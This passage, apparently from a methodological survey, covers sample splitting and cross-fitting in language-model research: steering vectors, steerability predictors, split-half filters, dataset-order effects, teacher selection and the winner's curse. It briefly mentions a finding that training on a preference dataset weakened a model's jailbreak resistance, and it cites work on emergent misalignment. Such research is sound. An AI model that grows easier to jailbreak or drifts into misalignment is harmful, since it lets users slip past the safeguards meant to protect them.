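However, the shuffled control may be stricter than it looks, because each shuffled direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between activations under two cues. With an R² of 0.95, nearly all of such a sum should lie in the small subspace that distinguishes one named option from another, so erasing a shuffled direction also removes some information about the cue. The comparison suggests that most of the effect is not specific to the two options, but it doesn't show that 61% to 76% of the effect is unrelated to cues.

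Llama-3.2-1B passed the rule when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. However, the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled ones and about twelve times as large as the random ones. The sizes differed even though all the directions had length one, because the size of an edit depends on how far the activation has to move along the direction. Larger edits could produce a larger effect by themselves, so Eftekharizadeh does not treat the pass as clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

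Without the separate test set, the experiment would have found a significant effect in the same model. On the selection questions, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh also tried two other methods, and both gave promising results at first. In one, 24 components of the model accounted for 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as comparable random sets did, but on a separate group of questions the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. In the other, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the measured probabilities by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt naming $X$ and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt naming $X'$. The effect hardly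 depended on the cue because the copied activations had landed on the wrong tokens.

One weakness of the main test is its choice of layer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read out, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model. Words in a prompt tend to be easiest to recover in layers near the input, whether or not later layers use that information. Eftekharizadeh decided against choosing the layer where an edit has the most effect, arguing that this would bias the test. Choosing the layer on one split and testing on another could avoid that bias, as long as the control directions went through the same search. In practice, though, 40 development questions are too few to find effects this small.

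### A direction that reads well and steers badly

In behavioural economics, the realization effect is people's tendency to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether the model Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and settled outcomes, and whether it uses that difference when choosing how much to bet.

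They wrote matched pairs of prompts, one about a paper outcome and one about a settled outcome. Their direction was the average difference in activations at layer 18 over 756 pairs. They split the data once and did not rotate which pairs were used for testing. They also computed a direction from all their pairs, including the test pairs, but left it out of the main results. The table shows how often the settled prompt in a pair lay further along the 756-pair direction than the paper prompt did. Guessing would give 50%.

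| Pairs scored | Number of pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs that defined the direction | 756 | 89.2% |
| Held-out pairs of the same kind | 756 | 91.1% |
| Held-out prompts that ask for a bet or investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| New prompts written by another model, DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% |
| New DeepSeek prompts that ask for a bet or investment | 12 | 75.0% |

The direction did no better on its own pairs than on held-out ones, so testing it on the pairs that defined it would have done little harm here, though the split was needed to find this out. Averaging 756 pairs leaves little noise compared with such a clear difference. The last row is weak evidence, since random guessing would get at least 9 of 12 pairs right about 7% of the time.

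To test whether the direction controls the model's answers, Walsh and Barkett added it to the model's activations on the 648 held-out prompts that ask for a bet or investment. The model had to state a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same prompt without steering. Steering towards "settled" at four different strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs. Steering towards "paper" also raised it, by 12 francs, but should have lowered it if the direction controlled the wager. The median change was zero every time, and the average risk level never moved by more than 0.1.

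Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals and compare the steered answers only with unsteered ones, not with answers steered along a random direction. Increases in both directions would fit a general disturbance that has little to do with paper and settled outcomes, but only a control direction could confirm this. About a quarter of the prompts were excluded from each comparison, mostly because the model's answers did not follow the required format.

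They also tested, without steering, whether the model bets more on prompts that lie further along the direction. It did, by 84 francs for each standard deviation. But the prompts also differed in topic, amount and other ways, and after they adjusted for these differences, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers. Testing on held-out prompts can't remove this confounding if those prompts have the same mix of topics and amounts.

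Two parts of the study are less independent than its main readout test. Walsh and Barkett used the DeepSeek prompts only for readout, so they tested steering on prompts from the original collection. They also checked whether steering could change the model's answer about whether an outcome was settled, using the all-pairs direction, which the test prompts had helped define. Steering one way raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%, while accuracy stayed near 50%. They treat this result only as a diagnostic, partly because some prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice, and suggest repeating the check with the 756-pair direction.

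### Can the activations show in advance where steering will work?

Steering vectors work well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. Two studies tested whether the activations used to define a vector can predict how well it will work. Both studies' hypotheses are about datasets, one for each behaviour, so the researchers had to split the prompts within each dataset and then compare the datasets.

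In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of answers. Braun used the same pairs to calculate a predictor of steering success, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the difference within each pair. This average is high when the differences point in similar directions. Braun then measured steering success on 500 other prompts.

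Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that steering moved in the wrong direction. The share of such prompts ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun reports that the rank correlations are statistically significant. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough to reach significance, so significance alone doesn't mean that similarity predicts steering accurately.

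Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They split each dataset in half once. One half defined the steering vector and the predictors, and the other measured steerability, which is how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as the vector gets stronger. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

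$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator is the sum of the variances of all the activations' entries within the target answers, plus the same sum within the opposite answers. The table compares this ratio with Braun's similarity measure, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups of activations separate, and intrinsic dimension is roughly how many dimensions the differences occupy.

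| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, six models | After removing differences between datasets | After removing differences between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average similarity to the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Each point is one dataset at one layer. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, closer to that of 38 separate datasets.

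To investigate why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. This supports the idea that steering works when the examples are good enough to recover the right direction, but it does not prove that the same happens in real models.

In both studies the vector and the predictor come from the same examples. This is appropriate, because the question is whether someone who has just computed a vector can judge it from those examples. Reusing the examples inflates the predictors slightly. Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, so even unrelated differences would have an average similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 for Braun's 250 pairs. Noise in the vector also adds at most about $1/n$ to the signal-to-noise ratio.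 These amounts are nearly the same for all datasets of equal size, so they can't produce a correlation with steerability on separate prompts.

The predictors are fixed formulas, so the researchers didn't need to hold out whole datasets. But if someone used the results to set a threshold, for example to steer only when the ratio exceeds a certain value, they would have to choose the threshold on some datasets and test it on others. Both studies measure success by the probabilities of answer tokens such as "A" or "Yes", so some of the gains may depend on the answer format.

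Braun's thesis contains two side analyses that reuse examples. The first tests how many pairs are needed to get a stable vector by comparing vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a similarity of more than 0.95 to the reference. But the 150 pairs were among the 500, so the two vectors shared some noise, which raised their similarity. If the pairs are independent, a similarity of 0.95 would fall to about 0.91 against a reference from 500 different pairs. That is still fairly stable, so the conclusion holds.

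The second analysis is more of a problem because Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on 500 activations for the target behaviour and 500 against it, then measured how well each one separated those same activations. The two groups hardly overlapped, even on datasets that were hard to steer, and Braun suggests that the classifiers found better directions than the difference between the averages. The clean separation doesn't show this, because with 4,096 entries per activation, 1,000 points would almost always separate as cleanly even with shuffled labels. Scoring the classifiers on other activations would have settled whether their directions were better. Braun's main result does not depend on the classifiers.

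### Keeping an effect if both halves agree

A search through many candidate features needs stronger protection than a test of one direction. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for habits that a model might pick up from preference data, which are pairs of replies with one marked as better. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. They then use statistical tests to pick out the features that differ most between the preferred and rejected replies, and treat these features as hypotheses about what the model will learn.

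Split-half agreement is a simple way to filter a long list of this kind. The researcher divides the data into two random halves, measures each effect in both, and keeps it only if it has the same sign in both. Like cross-fitting, this method uses disjoint sets, but neither half is used to test anything found in the other. It determines only whether to keep each effect and gives no new estimate of the effect's size.

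As a filter it is weak. A feature with no effect has the same sign in both halves half the time, so about 500 of 1,000 useless features would pass. It is weaker still if the researcher applies it to effects that are already significant in the full data. Let $z$ be an effect divided by its standard error in the full data. If the halves are random and equal in size, and the errors are roughly normal, the corresponding values in the halves are

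$$z_1 = \frac{z + w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{z - w}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $w$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. It depends on how the data happened to be divided, not on whether the effect is real. The signs agree whenever $|w|$ is smaller than $|z|$, and the probability of this is one minus the two-sided p-value. An effect with a p-value of 0.05 will therefore pass 95% of the time even if it was pure luck. The check adds nothing to the p-value that the researcher already has.

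Requiring the signs to agree also misses some real effects. If the true effect is as large as its standard error in the full data, the signs of the two halves will agree only about 64% of the time. The requirement also ignores size, so an effect of 0.50 in one half and 0.01 in the other would pass. Reporting the average of the two as the size of the effect would not remove the selection effect.

The check fails completely if the researcher computes a direction from all the data before dividing it. Suppose the activations in the flattery experiment did not really differ between agreeing and correcting replies, and had 4,096 independent entries with a variance of 1. A direction computed from all 300 prompts would still separate the two kinds of reply by about 5.2 standard deviations in both halves, because both helped to define it. Computing the direction from one half and applying it to the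 other would give a separation of about zero.

Split-half agreement can help detect when a few unusual examples produce the whole effect. In Eftekharizadeh's abandoned version, a single question dominated the average. Only one half can contain that question, so if nothing else supported the effect, the other half would show the opposite sign about half the time. The check is also more informative if the halves differ in a way that matters, such as who wrote the prompts. For random halves, it is better to choose the features in one half, measure them in the other, and then swap.

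Bhalla and colleagues can also test their hypotheses by training a model on the data. Their search led them to find that a model became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) after training on Dolci, a public preference dataset. In a separate experiment, they added examples of traits such as overconfidence to the training data and tried to stop a model from learning those traits. They took the direction for each trait from a separate synthetic dataset and counted how often the trait appeared in replies to two other collections of prompts. They used each collection of examples for only one purpose and did not swap their roles.

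## How has it been used to test predictions about training updates?

Developers often train a language model on several datasets in turn, for instance first on instructions and then on examples of what to refuse. The order can affect the finished model. Predicting the better order involves all three sets, G, P and T.

Trying every order of training datasets soon becomes impractical, because ten datasets can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) instead calculates which of two datasets should come first, using only the model as it is before training.

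### Why the order makes a difference

Let $\mathbf{g}_A$ and $\mathbf{H}_A$ be the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on dataset A at the starting parameters $\boldsymbol{\theta}_0$. Multiplying the Hessian by a small change in the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient. $\mathbf{g}_B$ and $\mathbf{H}_B$ are the same quantities for dataset B.

One training step on A moves the model to $\boldsymbol{\theta}_0 - \eta\,\mathbf{g}_A$. At this new point, B's gradient is no longer $\mathbf{g}_B$. It has become approximately

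$$\mathbf{g}_B - \eta\,\mathbf{H}_B\mathbf{g}_A.$$

A step on B subtracts $\eta$ times this new gradient, so the model ends at

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{AB} \approx \boldsymbol{\theta}_0 - \eta\,(\mathbf{g}_A + \mathbf{g}_B) + \eta^2\,\mathbf{H}_B\mathbf{g}_A.$$

Swapping the letters gives the result of training on B first:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{BA} \approx \boldsymbol{\theta}_0 - \eta\,(\mathbf{g}_A + \mathbf{g}_B) + \eta^2\,\mathbf{H}_A\mathbf{g}_B.$$

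The first two terms are the same in both, so only the curvature terms remain after subtraction:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{AB} - \boldsymbol{\theta}_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(\mathbf{H}_B\mathbf{g}_A - \mathbf{H}_A\mathbf{g}_B) = \eta^2\,\mathbf{b}$$

$\mathbf{b}$ is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two movements depends on their order. The order effect shrinks like $\eta^2$ and the error in the approximation like $\eta^3$, so halving the step size $\eta$ divides the order effect by four and the error by eight.

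The bracket describes a difference in parameters, but a developer wants to know which order works better for some purpose. Let E be a target dataset that represents this purpose, with gradient $\mathbf{g}_E$. The dot product of this gradient with the difference in parameters gives the approximate difference in loss:

$$L_E(\boldsymbol{\theta}_{AB}) - L_E(\boldsymbol{\theta}_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\,\mathbf{g}_E \cdot \mathbf{b}.$$

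If $\mathbf{g}_E \cdot \mathbf{b}$ is negative, training on A first should give a lower loss on E than training on B first, and if it is positive, a higher loss.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The losses are

$$L_A = (x-1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2, \qquad L_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2.$$

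A pulls $x$ towards 1, B pulls the sum $x+y$ towards 1, and the target wants $y$ to be 1. At the start, $\mathbf{g}_A = (-2, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g}_B = (-1, -1)$. The Hessians are

$$\mathbf{H}_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{H}_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives $\mathbf{H}_B\mathbf{g}_A = (-2,-2)$ and $\mathbf{H}_A\mathbf{g}_B = (-2, 0)$, so the bracket is $(0, -2)$. Multiplying it by $0.1^2$ gives $(0, -0.02)$, so the predicted final $x$ is the same for both orders, and the predicted final $y$ is 0.02 lower if A comes first.

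Taking the steps confirms this. A first moves the model to (0.2, 0), and B then moves it to (0.28, 0.08). In the other order, B moves it to (0.1, 0.1) and A to (0.28, 0.10). When A goes first, it has already raised the sum $x+y$, so B has less left to correct and raises $y$ less. (The match is exact because these losses are quadratic. Real losses would leave a small error.)

The target's gradient at the start is $(0, -1)$, so its dot product with the bracket is 2 and the predicted difference in loss is 0.02. The true losses on E are 0.4232 with A first and 0.4050 with B first, a difference of 0.0182. The prediction is slightly too large because the target's gradient changes as the parameters move. Both orders share the movement $-\eta(\mathbf{g}_A + \mathbf{g}_B)$, so Sweeney evaluates the gradient after that shared movement, here at (0.3, 0.1). The gradient there is $(0, -0.9)$, and the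 prediction becomes 0.018.

A simpler rule is to finish with the dataset whose gradient is more similar to the target's. In this example that is B, so the rule puts A first, which is the wrong order. Sweeney used the rule as a baseline on four language models. It gave the correct order in 61% to 78% of trials, compared with 82% to 92% for the bracket.

### How often the prediction was right

For each trial, Sweeney chose two source datasets and a target, ran the training in both orders, and checked whether the predicted order gave the lower loss. For instruction tuning, the datasets were task categories from Dolly, a public collection. For preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, they were the sources of another collection, UltraFeedback. Sweeney computed each score once, at the starting model, and used it to predict the outcome of both short and long runs.

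| Training | Trials | 1 step per dataset | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 480 | 98.1% | – | – | 73.1% | – |
| Preference tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 356 | 98.9% | – | – | 72.2% | – |
| Ordinary text, Llama-3.2-1B | 1,020 | 93.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary text, Llama-3.2-1B, AdamW optimiser | 1,020 | – | 47.7% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 46.7% |

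Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The first three rows use the plain training step assumed in the derivation, and their accuracy falls as training continues. With AdamW, accuracy is close to guessing, which is a serious limitation because AdamW is a standard optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, which also depend on the order, so the derivation leaves out part of the order's effect.

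The 65.3% accuracy after 50 steps has a p-value of about $10^{-22}$, which assumes the 1,020 trials are independent. They all draw on the same 17 kinds of text, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. An earlier run on Llama with one random seed and 204 trials gave 81.9% at five steps instead of 94.3%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so something else in the set-up may also have changed.

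A high overall accuracy can also hide mistakes in the trials where the order matters most. On Llama, the prediction was right in 92.0% of all one-step trials, but in only 82.4% of the quarter with the largest difference between the orders. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was higher in that quarter, at 95.7% compared with 87.7% overall.

Adding up pairwise predictions gives a way to rank many datasets. With three sources, this method found the best of the six possible orders in 175 of 200 cases. With 56 exam subjects and one step on each, checking every order is impossible, so Sweeney compared the resulting order with 500 random ones. It beat at least 99% of them, whereas sorting the subjects from largest to smallest gradient beat fewer than 1%.

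That baseline is stronger than it looks, because reversing the sequence reverses the sign of every pairwise effect, to leading order. So if sorting from largest to smallest gives one of the worst orders, sorting from smallest to largest should give one of the best. Sweeney acknowledges that the result does not apply to every way of sorting by gradient size. A fair comparison would choose the direction of sorting on other datasets and then test it on these.

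### Which examples did which job

Sweeney computed the gradients and Hessians on training batches and measured the final loss on held-out batches from the target. Both orders used the same training batches, so easier examples can't explain a difference between them. Sweeney chose the step size using a third set of examples.

| Job | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choosing the step size | a small pilot set, separate from the main trials |
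| G: gradients and Hessians | training batches from A, B and E |
| P: training steps | batches from A and B, the same in both orders |
| T: final loss | held-out batches from E |

The pilot set matters because accuracy depends heavily on the step size. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary text, accuracy was 56% at a step size of 0.0003 and 84% at 0.003. Choosing the step size that did best in the main trials would have produced a selection effect.

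T is separate from the other sets, but Sweeney does not say whether the model trained on the same batches that supplied the score. In the pilot runs for preference tuning, the predicted and actual differences between the two trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. Such a close match would be surprising if the gradients and the training steps came from different small samples, so the batches were probably shared, at least in that check. Sweeney does not describe rotating the sets between roles, so this is sample splitting with a separate test set, and G and P may overlap.

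If they do overlap, the accuracy is still a fair measure of how well the score predicts the effect of training on those particular batches. It may be too high for someone who computes the score on one sample and trains on another. Suppose that the steps are small enough for the formula to be exact, and that each set of batches adds its own random error to the true order effect. With shared batches, the same error enters the score and the training, so the predicted sign is always right. With separate batches, the sign can be wrong:

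| True effect ÷ standard deviation of the error | Shared batches | Separate batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 100% | 96% |

These figures come from a calculation that assumes normally distributed errors of equal size, not from measurements. In the first row, neither order is better in general, but one is better for the particular batches used, and the score always identifies it.

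The drop from 98% at one step to 73% at 20 could therefore have two causes. Sweeney attributes it to higher-order effects, which accumulate as the model moves away from the point where the score was computed. If the later steps also used new batches, some of the drop could come from noise that could not be predicted from the score. Running the experiment once with the same batches at every step and once with fresh ones would help separate the two causes.

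### The same bracket from other batches

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, examined which words the order effect changes. The method calculates how the bracket would shift the model's score for every token in its vocabulary and how much each token contributes to the predicted difference in loss. For code and news, for example, the most affected tokens included "Facebook" and "Washington".

To test whether this list depended on the particular batches, Sweeney recomputed the bracket from disjoint batches. A second check used the actual difference between the two trained models instead of the bracket. The table shows the share of the original 20 most affected tokens that each method recovered, averaged over three pairs of datasets with three seeds each.

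| Model | Bracket from disjoint batches | Actual difference between trained models | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 97% | 99% | 39–40% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 93% | 82% | 36–49% |

The bracket has to be compared with random directions of the same length, because some tokens respond to almost any change in the parameters and so show up for random directions too. Without this control, even a 35% overlap might look impressive, since two random lists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 would almost never share a token.

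The first column compares two estimates of the geometry and involves no training. The second compares the original bracket with a real update path. Together they give a lower limit on how well a bracket from one set of batches predicts a path driven by another, which neither column tests directly. On Llama, the disjoint-batch list misses 3% of the original tokens and the list from the trained models misses 1%, so the two lists must share at least 96% of their tokens on average. The limit is also 96% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 75% for Qwen-3-4B. The list of affected tokens therefore seems to depend on the pair of datasets and not just on the batches sampled from them.

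This is encouraging, but a list of tokens doesn't give the sign or size of the effect. Two brackets could have the same 20 most affected tokens and still differ in which order they predict is better.

### Repeated batches and fresh batches

Sweeney also measured how the effect grows over several training steps, once with the same batches repeated and once with fresh batches at every step. In theory, taking $k$ steps on each dataset should multiply the difference in loss by $k^2$, because each of the $k$ steps on A interacts with each of the $k$ steps on B. The next table shows the difference relative to its size after one step. The figures for repeated batches are calculated from the reported ratios of measured to predicted size.

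| Steps per dataset | Theory | Qwen-3-4B, same batches repeated | Qwen-3-4B, fresh batches | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fresh batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2.0 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 47 | 3.1 | 57.1 |

The theory holds well for a few steps when batches are repeated, then overestimates. With fresh batches, it fails on Qwen-3-4B but still works on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Sweeney warns that the two kinds of run are not comparable, because a bracket from the first batches applies to every step of a repeated run but only to the first step of a fresh one.

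Batch noise alone probably doesn't explain the Qwen-3-4B result. Eight steps on each dataset create 64 interactions. If these were just unrelated noise, their sum would typically be eight times as large as one of them, but the measured difference grew only about threefold. Fresh batches also don't always make the prediction fail, since it succeeded on the smaller model.

The set of affected tokens changed less than the size of the effect. Even after eight steps with fresh batches, at least 98% of the most affected tokens were on a list made from the one-step bracket. This figure overstates the agreement, because the list covered 1% of the whole vocabulary, while the most affected tokens were the top 1% of only those that occurred in the evaluation text. When Sweeney compared lists of equal size after a single step, they shared 53% of their tokens on Qwen-3-4B, compared with the 1% expected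 from two random lists.

### Correcting a model that trained in the other order

If the bracket describes the difference between the two orders, subtracting it from a model trained on A first should turn it into roughly the model trained on B first:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{AB} - \eta^2\,\mathbf{b} \approx \boldsymbol{\theta}_{BA}$$

Sweeney tried this with preference tuning on Qwen-3-4B, using "matched batches", where the bracket came from the same batches that had trained the model. Subtracting the bracket closed a median of 77% of the difference in held-out loss. Subtracting a random direction of the same length closed none of it, and adding the bracket roughly doubled the difference, as the formula predicts. The bracket had the right length as well as the right direction, since halving the prescribed subtraction closed about half the difference, while doubling it overshot and left a difference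 about as large as before.

Sweeney tested the method in a simplified form of reinforcement learning, in which a small model trains on its own replies, called rollouts. Formulas scored the rollouts for mathematical correctness, and for brevity and format. The correction worked when the bracket came from the same batch of rollouts as the training, but not when it came from a different batch. Sweeney concludes that the bracket corrects the particular sequence of updates that was made and is not a general property of the two sources of training.

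A less pessimistic explanation is that the two sources may have a stable order effect that is too small to estimate from a limited number of rollouts. To tell these explanations apart, one could keep the two sets of rollouts separate and make both much larger. If the correction then worked, the effect was stable and the smaller sets had been too noisy to estimate it. Otherwise, the effect was probably specific to each path.

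In another experiment, Sweeney corrected the model repeatedly, computing a new bracket from fresh batches each time, and closed about 90% of the difference for five of six pairs of datasets. But Sweeney calculated the size of each correction from the model's distance to $\boldsymbol{\theta}_{BA}$, the model trained in the other order, so the method requires having already trained in both orders. Even with fresh batches, it can show that the brackets point in useful directions, but not that they predict the result.

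The experiments on individual tokens used the outcome in a subtler way. Sweeney reduced the weight of ten tokens during training and closed a median of 32% of the difference on Qwen-3-4B, compared with 0.2% for control tokens that were about as common. The ten tokens were those that contributed most in the direction of the measured difference, so their selection depended partly on the result that the method was meant to change. This can't have mattered much, because the measured difference had the same sign in 89 of the 90 trials, and a rule fixed beforehand would nearly always have chosen the same tokens.

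### What matched and disjoint batches can test

Matched batches test whether the geometry explains what happened in a particular training run. Noise is not a problem for this test, because it contributed to the model's actual movement. If the formula fails on matched batches, the steps may have been too large, the code may be wrong, or the optimiser may do something that the formula omits. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used matched batches this way to check their calculation of order effects.

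Disjoint batches test whether geometry estimated from one sample predicts a run on another. A failure here is harder to interpret than one on matched batches, because the causes just listed are all still possible and the samples may also have been too small. It therefore makes sense to try matched batches first. If the formula works on those but fails on disjoint ones, the arithmetic is correct and the estimate doesn't generalize to new data.

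The right test depends on what a developer plans to do. If she has already chosen the exact batches for a short run, she can compute the bracket from them and use it to choose an order, and it doesn't matter that other batches might give a different answer. If she computes it from 100 examples of each dataset and then trains on a million, only the disjoint test is relevant.

The same applies to questions about past training. Sweeney used the bracket to work out which of two finished models had trained on A first, and was right in 66 of 72 cases after one step on each dataset. An investigator asking this wants to know about two particular models, so it would be reasonable to use their actual training batches if they are available.

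However, later training can erase the evidence. Sweeney took 20 pairs of models that differed only in the order of their first two datasets, then trained both models in each pair on a third. In 18 pairs, the difference between the models initially pointed the way the bracket predicted. In those 18, the median share of the difference that remained was 27% after four more steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. Sweeney had set a rule beforehand that required the difference to still point the predicted way in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, among other conditions. The result met this rule after four steps but not after eight.

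### Choosing a teacher from the student's gradients

Gradients can also predict the outcome of a whole training run. In distillation, a small "student" model trains on answers written by a larger "teacher". The teacher that solves the most problems doesn't always write the answers that are easiest to learn from, and testing each candidate means training a new student. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called GRACE for choosing a teacher without training any students.

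They take 512 prompts from the training data, collect four answers to each from a teacher, and compute the untrained student's gradient for every answer. After compressing each gradient to 512 numbers, they divide the prompts into ten folds, keeping all the answers to a prompt together. For each fold, they use the other nine to find out which directions the gradients usually take. They then measure the gradients in the fold that was left out, giving more weight to directions that are rare in the other nine. The score is the average over the ten folds:

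$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}_{-i}^{-1}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i\big)$$

$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i$ records the size and direction of the gradients in fold $i$, and $\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}_{-i}$ records the directions in the other nine folds, after scaling each gradient to length one and adding a small constant for stability. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by $\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}_{-i}$ gives rare directions extra weight. If one direction accounts for 1% of the total in the nine folds and another for 10%, a gradient along the first counts about ten times as much as an equally long one along the second. A low score is good, since it means the gradients are small and the other folds already cover their directions.

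Without the split, the formula could lose most of this information. Suppose that every gradient had length $c$ and that the same examples supplied both matrices. Then $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ would be $c^2$ times $\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}$, apart from the small constant, and the score would be

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}^{-1}\,c^2\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}\big) = 512\,c^2,$$

whatever the directions were. A teacher whose answers all pushed the student in different directions would get the same score as one whose answers were consistent, as long as the gradients were equally long. When the two matrices come from different prompts, an unusual answer can't make its own direction look common.

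Panigrahi and colleagues tested the GRACE score on 15 teachers from five model families. For a student with about one billion parameters learning to solve school mathematics problems, they compared GRACE with two simpler scores, one measuring only the size of the gradients and the other only the variety of their directions.

| Score | Rank correlation with the student's final accuracy | Accuracy lost by choosing the teacher with this score |
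|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Size of gradients | 0.53 | 10.8 points |
| Variety of directions | 0.44 | 14.5 points |

The last column compares the chosen teacher's student with the best student overall. Choosing the teacher by GRACE also produced students up to 7.4% better than choosing the best-performing teacher.

GRACE uses cross-fitting, but all ten folds belong to G. The students later train on a much larger set of teacher answers that includes the ones used for the score, so G lies inside P. The overlap is small, since the score uses about one sixtieth as many answers as the training. It is also appropriate, because the score is meant to describe the student's training data. The score uses no test problems, so T remains separate.

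The main weakness is that the correlation is based on only 15 teachers, several of them closely related. Panigrahi and colleagues also varied how randomly each teacher generated its answers, which added training runs but not independent models. This leaves considerable uncertainty about how well the score would rank teachers from a new family.

### Geometry computed before training

Researchers can also protect a forecast by computing the geometry before training begins, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their trait directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise extracts its subspace before the fine-tuning it forecasts. The outcome then cannot influence the hypothesis, as it easily could if a researcher looked for a direction in the fine-tuned model and then reported that training had moved the model that way.

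But geometry computed before training can still come from the training data. Sweeney's bracket is also computed from the model before training, but it can use the same batches that the model is about to train on. The flattery researcher would have to compute her direction both before fine-tuning and from prompts outside P.

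## How is it used when models, prompts and judges are evaluated?

Reusing examples can also distort an ordinary benchmark score, even when nobody estimates a direction or a gradient. Suppose a developer tries several prompts on the same test questions, keeps the one that scores highest and reports that score. The reported score is probably too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. She has the same problem if she uses those questions to pick a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or the threshold above which a classifier flags a reply.

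### How much of the best prompt's lead is real?

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these versions on a selection set. The study defines inflation as the selection score minus the accuracy on held-out examples.

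A simple model of noise predicts how large the inflation should be. Suppose the true accuracies of the rewrites have variance $\tau^2$, and the limited number of examples adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each score. If both are normally distributed, then on average

$$\frac{\text{true lead of the winner}}{\text{measured lead of the winner}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

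where the lead is the distance from the average rewrite. The study compared the measured ratio with the one implied by this kind of model in nine settings, using between 8 and 256 examples, and found that the curse was about as large as the noise predicts. Its error bars leave out variation between runs, so the agreement is less certain than they suggest.

The next table applies the formula to an invented case in which four rewrites have true accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. All figures are in percentage points.

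| Examples in the selection set | Measured lead of the winner | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
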